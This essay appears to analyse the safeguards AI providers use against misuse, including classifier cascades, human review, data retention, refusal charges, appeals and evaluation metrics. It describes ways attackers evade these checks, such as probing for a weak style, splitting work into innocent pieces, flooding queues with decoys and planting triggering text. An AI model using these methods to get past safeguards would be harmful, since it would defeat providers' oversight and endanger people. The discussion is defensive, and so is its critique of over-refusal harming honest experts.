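Most of what is known about the effects on reviewers comes from social media moderation. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress and similar conditions. Reviewers of AI conversations see fewer videos of real violence, but they may spend an hour reading one person's plans for a massacre or suicide. They then have to decide whether to act, and to live with that decision if they dismiss the case and read about the user in the news months later.

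*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) found that showing moderators images in gray instead of color made the work less distressing, but there is no equivalent for written threats. An AI summary can spare reviewers the full text, but they will miss some cases. Providers can also rotate people off violent cases, cap the hours they spend on them and pay for counseling. Rotation reduces accuracy, because experienced reviewers were the least likely to follow a wrong suggestion in Dratsch's study, and replacing them takes time.

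## How attackers exploit escalation and what defends against it

Tired reviewers and imperfect classifiers make mistakes even when nobody is trying to cause them. Attackers look for those mistakes and repeat whatever got through, so a filter's error rate depends partly on who is using it.

### Why average error rates mislead

Suppose harmful requests come in ten styles, and a filter misses 1% of requests in nine of them and 50% in the tenth. If attackers use all ten styles equally, the filter misses 5.9%, about the same as the cascade in the running example. If they discover the weak style and all switch to it, the filter misses 50%, even though the provider has changed nothing. With 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, false passes rise from 59 to 500.

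The average miss rate is still useful for estimating how often careless attackers get through, since they never find the weak style. For determined attackers, the provider needs to know the miss rate on the worst style a skilled team can find, which may stay high. Kramár and colleagues cite arguments that stopping attackers who adapt is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, and they suggest combining classifiers with measures aimed at the user.

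### Whether abstaining helps against an opponent

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the option to abstain helps less than one might expect, even though noticing that someone has tampered with an input seems easier than classifying it correctly. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. Tramèr compared classifiers that must always answer with detectors, which may also reject an input. A detector is robust at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

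Tramèr uses any such detector to construct a classifier that is robust at ε/2. When the detector rejects an altered input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of it for one the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search always succeeds because the original input is within ε/2. The label is correct because the accepted input is at most ε from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance. He also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. So if computing time doesn't matter, the option to reject only doubles the size of the alteration a system can withstand.

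Tramèr used this to check published claims about 14 image detectors. Twelve of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector's developers, for example, claimed 75% accuracy under attack, but the best known classifier managed only 30% at half that distance. The claims were so high mainly because most developers had tested against fixed attacks that didn't adapt to the detector. The comparison is a good reason to doubt the claims, but it doesn't prove them false, because the search may take impossibly long.

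The theorem requires a way to measure the distance between inputs and a limit on how far an attacker can change them. A request rewritten as a story may share few words with the original, so the result doesn't transfer directly to misuse filters. Tramèr also counts every rejection of an altered input as a success for the defender. In a cascade, a rejection only sends the case to another check, which can still get it wrong.

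Putting robust checks in a series doesn't necessarily make the series robust either. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies image classifiers that can certify an answer, meaning they can prove that no alteration to the image below a set size would change it. The cascade tries the models in order and returns the first certified answer. Suppose the first model can't certify its answer for an image, and the second certifies the answer "cat". If the image is altered slightly, the first model might certify the answer "dog". Both certificates are correct for their own models, but the cascade's answer has changed.

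In one test, a cascade supposedly gave certified, accurate answers on 97% of images, but the team's attack cut its accuracy to 11%. A weighted vote preserves the guarantee, but every model then has to run on every input, so the provider loses the savings of a cascade. These percentages don't carry over to misuse filters, which have no such certificates and face attackers who aren't limited to small changes. But misuse filters share the underlying weakness, because an attacker who can influence which stage gives the verdict will choose the most lenient one.

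### Work split into small requests

To catch an attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking pieces, a provider has to join the evidence from many requests.

Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as an honest user to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about three in 100,000. Ten independent requests of this kind multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the chance to about 37%.

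Real requests are rarely independent, though. A penetration tester who sends one of these requests will probably send the other nine too, because they are all part of her job. If the ten requests carry only as much information as three independent ones, the chance is about 0.03%. A provider that counted each request as independent evidence would suspect people in some professions just for doing their jobs. Providers should look for steps that fit together into one harmful project, and give more weight to a combination that the user's known work doesn't explain.

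An attacker can also spread the steps over several accounts and several weeks. The provider can then connect the steps only if it has kept the earlier requests or some record of them.

### Thirty days of retained traffic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts and answers on its most capable models. The rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, meaning that the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them, because Anthropic already kept consumer conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two reasons for the rule. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, and espionage or data extortion campaigns show up only when a classifier can compare many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that attackers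 have used credentials stolen from customers, which is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior.

These are good reasons, but the loss of privacy is large. In the running example, 30 days of traffic is 3 billion exchanges, of which 30,000 are harmful. Anthropic limits access to a small group of approved reviewers, who can read conversations only through a controlled process, such as review after an automatic flag. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. These controls protect against curious staff, but they don't help a law firm or bank whose own obligations forbid it from leaving client data with another company.

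Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted internal use. Despite the article's title, 30-day retention remains the default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications, while real-time classifiers still check all traffic. Anthropic was evidently willing to accept some loss of detection for these customers, at least for a few months.

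The planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer keep the data in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Automatic systems check a rolling window of traffic and send flags to the customer, whose staff review them. This works well when a thief has stolen an employee's login, since the customer can ask the employee, but badly if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how its systems would connect the parts of a project split between two customers with separate storage.

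OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar plan called Private Safety Processing, in which automatic systems compare related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of a problem. Staff can't read the content even when the systems flag it, so a wrongly accused customer may have to share confidential material to appeal a restriction. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing the system with early customers, so there is no public evidence yet of how much misuse it catches.

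Storage under the customer's control looks like the better compromise for established businesses, because the provider already knows who they are. Retention by the provider is easier to justify for new or anonymous customers. But even 30 days of retention won't reveal everything, because an attacker who sends one step a week will never have more than five steps in the window.

### Verdicts used as feedback

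If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tries 50 times has about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A skilled attacker does better than that by learning something about the filter from every refusal.

The provider can limit repeated attempts, for example by pausing an account after five flagged requests in a row. The chance of success within those five attempts would be about 27%. But an attacker with ten accounts would again have 50 attempts, so the limit must apply to groups of linked accounts as well as individual ones.

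Honest users also retry after a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* recommends it, because editing the earlier message often helps. A limit that counted every rewording as an attack would punish people for following this advice. A fairer limit would count only attempts that keep the dangerous part of a request while changing its presentation, though detecting these needs a more capable check.

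Hiding verdicts would take the feedback away from everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made its hidden limits visible after a backlash. A compromise is to say which policy area caused a refusal but not how close the request came to the threshold. Anthropic's API already returns a category and a short explanation without a score.

An attacker who has learned roughly where the threshold lies can stay just below it. Random review makes this riskier. If a provider reviews 1% of the exchanges just below the threshold, an attacker who sends 100 of them has about a 63% chance that someone reads at least one. If 100,000 exchanges a day fall in that range, the provider needs 1,000 reviews a day, which take up more than ten of the 60 reviewers' shifts. Sampling all traffic equally would be almost useless, because the cascade's 60 daily misses are scattered among nearly 100 million exchanges.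 Under both kinds of sampling, reviewers read private conversations that no check has flagged, so the provider should hide account names and let an automatic check do most of the reading.

### Charging for refused requests

Anthropic also tries to make probing more expensive. Under the current rules in its *Refusals and fallback*, developers pay for the input of some requests that the classifier refuses before the model has written anything. They pay for refusals about biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not for those about cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for any of these early refusals or count them toward a customer's rate limits, which cap how much the customer can send in a given time. All of them now count toward those limits.

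Charging for refused requests is unlikely on its own to stop a well-funded attacker. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens, so 10,000 refused requests of 1,000 tokens each cost $100. The deterrent is stronger for attacks that need very long prompts. The rate limit probably matters more, because it slows down even an attacker who doesn't care about the price.

Honest users may pay most of the charges. If every flag in the running example led to a one-cent charge, honest users would pay about $500 a day and attackers about $9. Anthropic says it charges in the categories with few false positives, but when attacks are rare, most refusals can still be wrong. Its count of false positives also leaves out honest virologists who ask about a restricted topic, and they may pay for both the refusal and the weaker model's answer.

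A one-cent charge is a small injustice, but a researcher who sends long documents many times a day could pay far more. For developers who turn on automatic fallback, Anthropic reduces repeated charges by usually sending later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. It could also waive the charge for the first few refusals each month and refund it after a successful appeal, while still charging persistent probers. It is sensible to keep cybersecurity refusals free until they become more accurate, even though this allows probing in that area without charge.

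### Queues flooded and reviewers worn down

An attacker who can't get past a reviewer may try to keep the reviewer busy. In the running example, the 60 reviewers handle the 5,760 highest-scoring flags each day and find 600 harmful exchanges. If an attacker adds 5,760 harmless decoys with equally high scores, and the reviewers take cases at random, the reviewers find only about 300. The share of harmful cases they review also falls from about 10% to 5%, which may make them more likely to dismiss a harmful one.

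Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied a related attack on the router, the software that sends each case to one of several models or experts. An attacker alters the input slightly so that the router sends the case to an unsuitable expert, or to a particular expert whom the attacker wants to overload. Their defense, SARD, trains the router against the worst alterations of limited size. They prove that minimizing SARD's training loss leads towards the best possible assignment under such alterations.

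The proof assumes that the models and experts stay fixed and that the attacker can make only limited changes. It concerns the training objective, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular case will reach the right expert. It also doesn't protect against large numbers of decoys, because even a perfect router will send all 5,760 to reviewers if they are truly borderline.

A provider has to defend against volume through the design of the queue itself. It can give each group of linked accounts one place in the general queue, so that thousands of decoys from 100 accounts become 100 cases. It should rank each group by its most serious message, or an attacker could hide a threat among trivial messages. It can also reserve reviewers for severe cases. If ten of the 60 reviewers handle only threats to life and weapons work, they can review 960 such cases a day, however many fraud decoys arrive.

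Reviewers reserved for severe cases will sometimes have nothing urgent to do while honest users in other queues wait for a restriction to be lifted. These reviewers could take ordinary cases in quiet periods, as long as they switch to a severe case when one arrives. An attacker could also send decoys to the reserved queue, but these would have to look like serious crimes, which gives the provider a strong reason to suspend the accounts that sent them.

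### When review is late or unavailable

A flood does the most damage if the system is lenient when nobody can review a case. Failing open means passing a request when a check doesn't finish, and failing closed means withholding the answer. Suppose that the cascade's second stage is unavailable for a day. Under the costs used earlier, the three possible defaults for the 5 million escalated exchanges compare as follows (all figures invented):

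| Default | Loss to harmless users | Loss from harmful exchanges | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fail open | 0 | 9.9 million | 9.9 million |
| Fail closed by refusing | 5.0 million | 0 | 5.0 million |
| Fall back to a weaker model | 0.5 million | 0.1 million | 0.6 million |

The real gap between the first row and the others would probably be wider, because attackers who knew about the outage would send more requests while it lasted. Failing open also gives them a reason to cause an outage. Failing closed removes that reason, but someone who only wants to disrupt the service can still cause an outage and deny it to millions of people. Fallback limits both kinds of damage if the weaker model has enough spare capacity.

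Anthropic's API fails closed at this point. If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands, and Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect. OpenAI similarly tells developers whose AI agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions that they should pause ambiguous or high-risk steps for human approval and fail closed when review is unavailable. Failing closed is especially important here because an agent's action on a live system may be impossible to undo.

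Account restrictions need a time limit as well, or an honest user could stay locked out for as long as the queue is full. OpenAI's instructions for appeals mention a seven-day period, so its temporary restrictions on cyber models apparently end after a week. However, patient attackers can wait for a restriction to end. For serious cases, the provider should extend the restriction, but only after a person has looked at the evidence.

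The only good way to handle police referrals is to have a reviewer on call at all hours. When no reviewer is available, software shouldn't report someone to the police by default, but if it doesn't, a real threat goes unreported.

### Harmless users made to trigger the filter

Because Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, a saboteur could trigger them by placing alarming material where someone else's AI system will read it. The victim may then get a refusal or a weaker model at a critical moment. The effect can be serious even when nobody planned it, as the Hugging Face responders found.

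If a company's users share access without separate identifiers, one malicious user can also get the whole company suspended. Similarly, someone who misuses a stolen login can get its owner banned.

The defence is to record where the suspicious text came from and who sent the request. Text from a web page should count for much less against an account than words the user typed. But the filter must still be able to block the answer, or attackers could put their own requests in a file and get the lenient treatment intended for victims. Before a provider suspends an account, a reviewer should also check whether the flagged material fits the rest of the user's work.

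This defense needs more data about honest users. Separate identifiers keep one user's behavior from affecting the others, but they also let the model provider track individual users of another company's app. Tracing the source of a flag takes reviewers' time, and a saboteur's victims will want an answer quickly. Anthropic's billing rule makes no exception for text the user didn't write, so a victim of sabotage may have to pay for the refusal.

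### New accounts and misused verification

A ban works only if the provider recognizes the user when she comes back, which OpenAI failed to do in the Tumbler Ridge case. Providers can link accounts through payment details, devices and patterns of use, and can put tighter limits on new accounts. On several models, for example, Anthropic applies a restriction called preserved thinking only to API accounts created since August 31, 2026, because it finds distillation-related abuse most concentrated among new accounts.

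But most new users are honest. If 100,000 people open accounts in a day and 50 of them are returning attackers, tighter limits affect about 2,000 honest newcomers for each attacker. That may be acceptable for a week of lower rate limits, but not for refusing all sensitive work. Linking accounts also produces false matches, since people in a university or a shared house may use the same network. A shared network alone should lead to closer checks, never to a ban.

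Attackers can also steal a verified account or recruit its owner. In the earlier example, trusted access was worthwhile when one attacker in 200 could pass the check but not when one in 100 could. Even at one in 100, it would be worthwhile if later monitoring stopped half of the attackers who got in before they could do any harm. Checks on a user should therefore continue after verification.

OpenAI limits what a thief can do with a stolen approval. An approval for Daybreak Blue applies only to a particular person or service, using a particular project, model and product, and a project that uses GPT-6 Cyber must list the network addresses it will connect from. These limits are inconvenient for a consultant who changes clients every month or a responder who has to work from a hotel. Monitoring verified users also means watching most closely the people who have already given up the most privacy.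 A provider can make this fairer by telling users in advance what it monitors and, unless the danger is immediate, asking about unusual activity before withdrawing access.

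## Checking whether the pipeline works

A provider with all these defenses in place still needs to know how much misuse gets past them. It can't measure this directly from its records, because they mostly cover what the filter flagged, and the filter usually doesn't flag successful attacks. Several of the usual figures are also easy to misread.

### What the usual figures mean

The flag rate is the share of traffic that the whole system flags, rightly or wrongly. It puts a rough ceiling on the false-block rate, the share of harmless exchanges that the provider refuses or downgrades, but doesn't measure it. In the running example, where every count is invented, the cascade flags about 51,000 of 100 million exchanges, or 0.051%. If the provider acts on every flag, the false-block rate is 0.050%. The two rates are nearly equal only because almost every flag is wrong. If attackers sent an extra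 100,000 harmful requests one day and the filter caught 94,000 of them, the flag rate would nearly triple, but the false-block rate wouldn't change.

A flag rate also depends on the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's live traffic, those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

The escalation rate mainly measures how much work the first stage passes to later stages. It falls if the first stage gets better at clearing harmless exchanges, but also if attackers learn to score below the threshold.

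Precision after review is the share of reviewed flags that reviewers confirm, so it depends on which flags they read. In the running example, the same filter has a precision of 1.8% if they read a random sample and about 10% if they read the 5,760 highest-scoring flags. Precision after review also depends on reviewers' mistakes. If they read all 51,000 flags, missed 30% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, they would confirm about 1,160 flags. The measured precision would be 2.3%, and more than 40% of the confirmed flags would be harmless.

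Time to review is misleadingly short if the provider counts only finished cases. If the 60 reviewers always took the newest flag, they might finish most of their reviews within minutes of the flag's arrival, while nearly nine in ten flags never got a review. A better measure is the share of all flags that a person reviewed in time to change the outcome.

A filter's recall on a test set depends on the mix of attacks in it. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 42.5% of attacks rewritten as stories. Its recall would be about 94% on a test with nine known jailbreaks for every story, and about 62% with the ratio reversed. Its recall in use depends on the mix that attackers actually send, which can't be learned from either test.

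Results also depend on who labels the test prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort their prompts, and people then checked the borderline and harmful ones. GPT-4 later raised false alarms on only 1.5% of the harmless prompts. But a model will rarely raise a false alarm on a prompt it has already judged harmless. The team kept a separate set for evaluating GPT-4, which should reduce this problem.

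### Cases without a verdict

Reviewers judge only the cases they see, and nearly all of those are flagged. For the other 100 million or so exchanges a day, nobody records whether the filter was right. The 60 daily false passes in the running example are known only because the example is invented. A filter that missed 60 attacks a day and one that missed 6,000 could both leave a review record of 51,000 flagged exchanges, 940 of them harmful.

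Retraining can hide the problem further. A classifier retrained only on reviewed cases gets better at separating harmful from harmless requests among those that look suspicious, but it learns nothing about the attacks it missed. The provider then sees higher precision and a lower flag rate while the same attacks keep getting through.

Blocking a request before the model answers also removes evidence, because a reviewer can't check whether the answer would have been dangerous.

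Some missed cases come to light through victims, police or the press, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account did. These reports help expose weaknesses, but they can't show how common a weakness is because they leave out cases such as fraud that nobody traces to a chatbot.

### Searching for missed attacks

A provider has several ways to look for harmful exchanges its pipeline missed. The table uses the running example, with the made-up assumption that 50,000 of the cleared exchanges scored just below the second stage's threshold and that 25 of these were harmful.

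| Method | Effort | Likely result | What the provider can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 10,000 passed exchanges | No harmful ones | The share of all passed traffic that is harmful, very roughly |
| Sampling by score | 10,000 of the 50,000 near misses | About 5 harmful ones | Misses just below the threshold |
| Planted tests | 1,000 known attacks | About 940 caught | Recall on attacks like the planted ones |
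| Red-teaming | Hundreds of hours of expert work | Perhaps a few working attacks | How hard it is for a skilled person to get through |

The random audit is the only method that covers all passed traffic fairly, but misuse is too rare for it. A sample of 10,000 has a 99.4% chance of containing no harmful exchanges. After such a clean result, the provider can ask how large the harmful share *p* could be and still leave a 5% chance of finding none in *n* exchanges:

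(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 10,000 reviews, the limit is 0.03%, or 30,000 harmful exchanges a day. Reviewers can't use the clean audit to distinguish the filter in the example from one that catches 940 attacks and misses 30,000. For a 95% chance of finding even one of the 60 misses, they would need to read about 5 million passed exchanges, which would take the team of 60 more than two years.

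The same audit works well for common kinds of misuse. If 1% of passed exchanges were spam, reviewers who checked 10,000 of them would find about 100 cases and could estimate the share at roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

A language model can read far more than people can, and Kath and colleagues describe models that check past moderation decisions for bias and inconsistency. If a model read 5 million passed exchanges and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, reviewers would get about 5,000 cases, of which at most about three would be harmful. They could review them all in less than a day. But an attack that got past the second stage may also get past a similar model. Kath and colleagues also cite research in which some language models labeled too little text as abusive and others too much, so the auditing model needs testing too.

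Sampling by score puts the effort where misses are more common. In the cascade, 50 of the 60 misses are exchanges that stage one escalated and stage two cleared. If reviewers read one in five of the near misses and find five harmful ones, each stands for five, so the estimate is 25. In general, if *πᵢ* is the chance that reviewers read exchange *i*, then

estimated misses = the sum of 1/*πᵢ* over the harmful exchanges found.

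With only five cases found, the true number of harmful near misses could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 58. The weights also make low-scoring exchanges hard to include. If reviewers read one in 10,000 of them, a single harmful case would add 10,000 to the estimate, but if they read none, the estimate would leave out every attack disguised well enough to get a low score.

Planted tests avoid the shortage of real cases. If the filter catches 940 of 1,000 planted attacks, its recall on attacks of that kind is 94%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points. That margin covers chance in the choice of test cases, but not the difference between how attackers and testers write, which could matter far more, as the two mixtures for the DeepMind probe showed. Tests also go out of date as the provider trains against them.

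A provider can also plant test cases in the review queue to measure how many its reviewers miss. The reviewers mustn't recognize them, but whoever makes the final decision on a police referral must know which cases are tests. Otherwise, officers could turn up at a real address over an invented threat.

Red-teaming gives a rough estimate of how long an attack takes. In Anthropic's tests, four jailbreaks got through the last-generation filter on all eight target questions, after an average of 27 hours each. One such jailbreak got through the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. These figures can't be used to estimate the share of harmful traffic that gets through, because nobody knows how many real attackers would spend that long. Failing to find a jailbreak is also weaker evidence than finding one, since the next team may have better tools.

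### Before and after a release

A provider can use a shadow deployment like Anthropic's to measure the filter's flag rate and compute use before the filter can refuse anyone. It can't learn how people will react to refusals this way. Anthropic ran its shadow deployment in December, which may have fewer laboratory questions than October because of the winter holidays.

Running the old and new filters on the same traffic partly solves the missing-label problem. Suppose that on one day the old filter alone flags 16,000 exchanges and the new one alone flags 5,000. The 60 reviewers can read all 21,000 in under four days. If they find 10 harmful exchanges in the first group and 30 in the second, the new filter caught 20 more attacks with 11,000 fewer flags. The provider can tell which filter did better that day without knowing how many attacks both missed.

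Providers need to test for false alarms separately on ordinary traffic and on harmless expert questions. The selected DeepMind probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, but 6.7% of short, harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless security conversations with several turns. If short security questions made up 1% of traffic and ordinary prompts the rest, the combined rate would be 0.76%, and the provider might not notice that it was flagging one security question in 15. The ranking of filters can also change with the type of traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged fewer ordinary prompts than the probe (0.3%) but more of the short security questions (14.1%). Cunningham and colleagues set all their classifiers to refuse the same share of WildChat, and their probe still flagged harmless science more often than the others did.

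The data for setting the threshold should differ from the data for the final test. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts. Live traffic will also differ from whatever the provider has collected, so a test on nearly identical data would be too easy. One variant of their probe caught every attack hidden in a long prompt but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The data for setting its threshold contained no long prompts, so the fault showed up only in the separate test.

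Anthropic's team tested its probe only on attacks by red-teamers whose work had never appeared in the training data, so the probe couldn't do well just by recognizing a familiar attacker's habits. Even a good test set becomes less useful when the provider keeps using it to choose between versions, so it helps to keep one set unused until the last decision before release.

Thresholds need rechecking afterwards. A probe reads the activations of one model, so a new model requires a new test. A more capable model also makes each false pass more harmful, even if the classifier is as accurate as before. A change in users can matter just as much. If a new product for laboratories brings in thousands of biologists, false blocks may rise even though the filter hasn't changed. If the base rate in the running example rose tenfold, precision would rise from 1.8% to about 16%, and the provider could justify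 refusing requests that it had previously passed.

### Warning signs

Each of these signs has more than one possible cause, so the last column gives a way to narrow them down.

| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The queue grows while the flag rate stays level | Harder cases or fewer reviewers | Minutes per case, compared with last month |
| The flag rate jumps overnight | A faulty update, a news event or a flood of decoys | The previous version's flags on the same traffic |
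| The flag rate drops for no known reason | A stage that fails open, or a new way around the filter | Planted tests at every stage |
| Reviewers nearly always agree with the machine | Deference to the score, or too little time | Harmless planted cases with high scores |
| Complaints come mostly from one profession | A classifier that reacts to the profession's vocabulary | That profession's harmless questions |
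| Complaints suddenly stop | Hidden downgrades or a broken appeal form | Notices and forms, as a user sees them |

The provider needs to know separately how many harmful cases reviewers catch and how many harmless ones they clear, because a high rate of agreement with the filter or of correct verdicts is weak evidence of good reviewing. In the running example, only about one in ten of the 5,760 highest-scoring flags is harmful. Reviewers who confirmed 95% of them would be wrong in nearly 4,900 cases, while reviewers who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right about nine times in ten.

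Complaints from one group deserve a quick look even when nobody can verify them. In the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, users of OpenAI's Codex coding tool complain of bans for "Cyber Abuse", and one claims that a bot rejected an appeal within 10 minutes. Some of these users may have broken the rules, but OpenAI has admitted to similar errors. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces a status notice about users whom OpenAI wrongly suspended on June 5 and restored in under three hours. In the thread *Account Deactivated*, a user named rvarella complained of appeals denied without explanation, and a reply acknowledged a known issue that had closed some accounts by mistake.

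The timing of complaints can help separate these causes. A software fault tends to produce a burst of complaints from all kinds of users, while a classifier that wrongly flags a profession's vocabulary produces a steady stream from people in that profession.

### What appeals reveal

Users banned from Anthropic's products can appeal. Anthropic (2026) reports the outcomes for the first half of 2026 on its Transparency Hub. The earlier rows below come from editions published in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026, and the percentages are calculated from the rounded totals.

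| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

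In the last period, bans rose nearly eightfold and the success rate of appeals tripled. The most obvious explanation is that Anthropic banned many more people by mistake, but it could also have become more generous on appeal or started banning a different mix of accounts. The ban totals include breaches of its terms and its rules on supported regions as well as misuse. The January edition already described the totals this way, so their broader scope doesn't explain the latest jump.

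Neither percentage is the rate of wrongful bans. Most banned users never appeal. Some know they broke the rules, and others may find it easier to open a new account or switch to a competitor. Those who do appeal include people who broke the rules but have nothing to lose by trying. The person deciding the appeal can also repeat the original mistake.

The provider could get a much better estimate by having reviewers judge 1,000 randomly chosen bans, whether or not the user appealed, without seeing the first verdict. If 20 were wrong, the estimated rate would be 2%, give or take 0.9 points. Across 11.4 million bans, that hypothetical rate would mean about 228,000 wrongful ones, more than five times the number overturned. Random sampling works here because wrongful bans are probably far more common among bans than attacks are among passed exchanges.

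These figures don't cover single refusals or fallbacks. People also can't contest a downgrade they don't know about, as with Anthropic's original hidden limits on Fable 5.

### Appeals as a right

An appeal also matters to the person who files it, even if the provider learns nothing from it. A banned user may have lost months of work and can hardly defend herself without knowing the accusation. At a minimum, she needs a reason for the ban, a chance to add evidence and a reviewer who didn't make the first decision.

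The volume of appeals does not justify leaving their review to software. At five minutes each, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would take about 33,000 hours to review, which is roughly six months of full-time work for 32 people. Harder cases would take longer, but even at 20 minutes each, the company would need fewer than 130 people over the same period.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms such a right, with at least six months to contest a suspension or closed account free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on each complaint, and it may not be fully automated. If the Codex user's account of a bot's rejection is accurate and Article 20 applied to that ban, OpenAI would have broken this rule.

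It probably doesn't apply to most conversations with an AI assistant. The act defines an online platform as a hosting service that spreads users' information to the public, which a private chat doesn't do. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the act. The cover letter to OpenAI's 2025 report cites Article 24(1), which applies to online platforms, so OpenAI seems to treat part of its service as one. OpenAI's report for 2024 covers ChatGPT accounts the company closed for breaking the law or its content rules, but reporting these closures doesn't settle whether each user has an Article 20 right to contest them.

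On August 31, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The designation alone does not give banned users a right to a human reviewer, because Article 20 of the act applies to platforms, not search engines. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the additional duties apply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the duties for the search function include risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. They consider the legal status of the chat function unsettled, but think OpenAI may also have to assess it as a related system.

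OpenAI offers appeals, and its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists them among its procedures alongside a way to report illegal content. But the company may not respond to what people submit. Researchers at CCDH, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old in Dublin and reported harmful answers through OpenAI's EU form. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the company responded to only one of the 20 reports. These reports were about bad content, so the result may not carry over to appeals against bans, but outsiders could test those in a similar way.

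### Which figures outsiders have checked

Most figures about in-house filters come from the companies that built them. Anthropic measured its own flag rates and its 85% cut in biology fallbacks, and compiles its own totals of bans and appeals. Google DeepMind's team tested its probes on its own data. In 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues couldn't include the large providers' in-house filters in their comparison because outsiders had no access to them.

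Outsiders have been more involved in red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI for attacking various versions of their system. But Anthropic itself designed and scored the tests that produced the paper's vulnerability counts. FAR.AI also tested OpenAI's biology safeguards. Red-teaming can confirm that a weakness exists, but checking a flag rate requires live traffic.

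Refusals of harmless prompts are easier to check, because anyone with an account can send the same questions to several models. Wintermute et al. and Weidener et al. did this for biology without needing the companies' records, and other researchers can repeat their tests.

Anthropic also included one figure in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Companies can face legal action over false statements in such filings, so the estimate deserves more trust than a marketing claim, but it is not an independent count. It also isn't a base rate for harmful questions, since a customer in an unsupported region could break the rules while sending only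 harmless ones.

The audits required of ChatGPT's search function may eventually bring more outside checks, though they won't necessarily cover its misuse filters. An auditor could learn something useful about the filters without reading users' conversations. The provider could let the auditor plant attacks that its own staff had never seen, and publish how many the filter caught.
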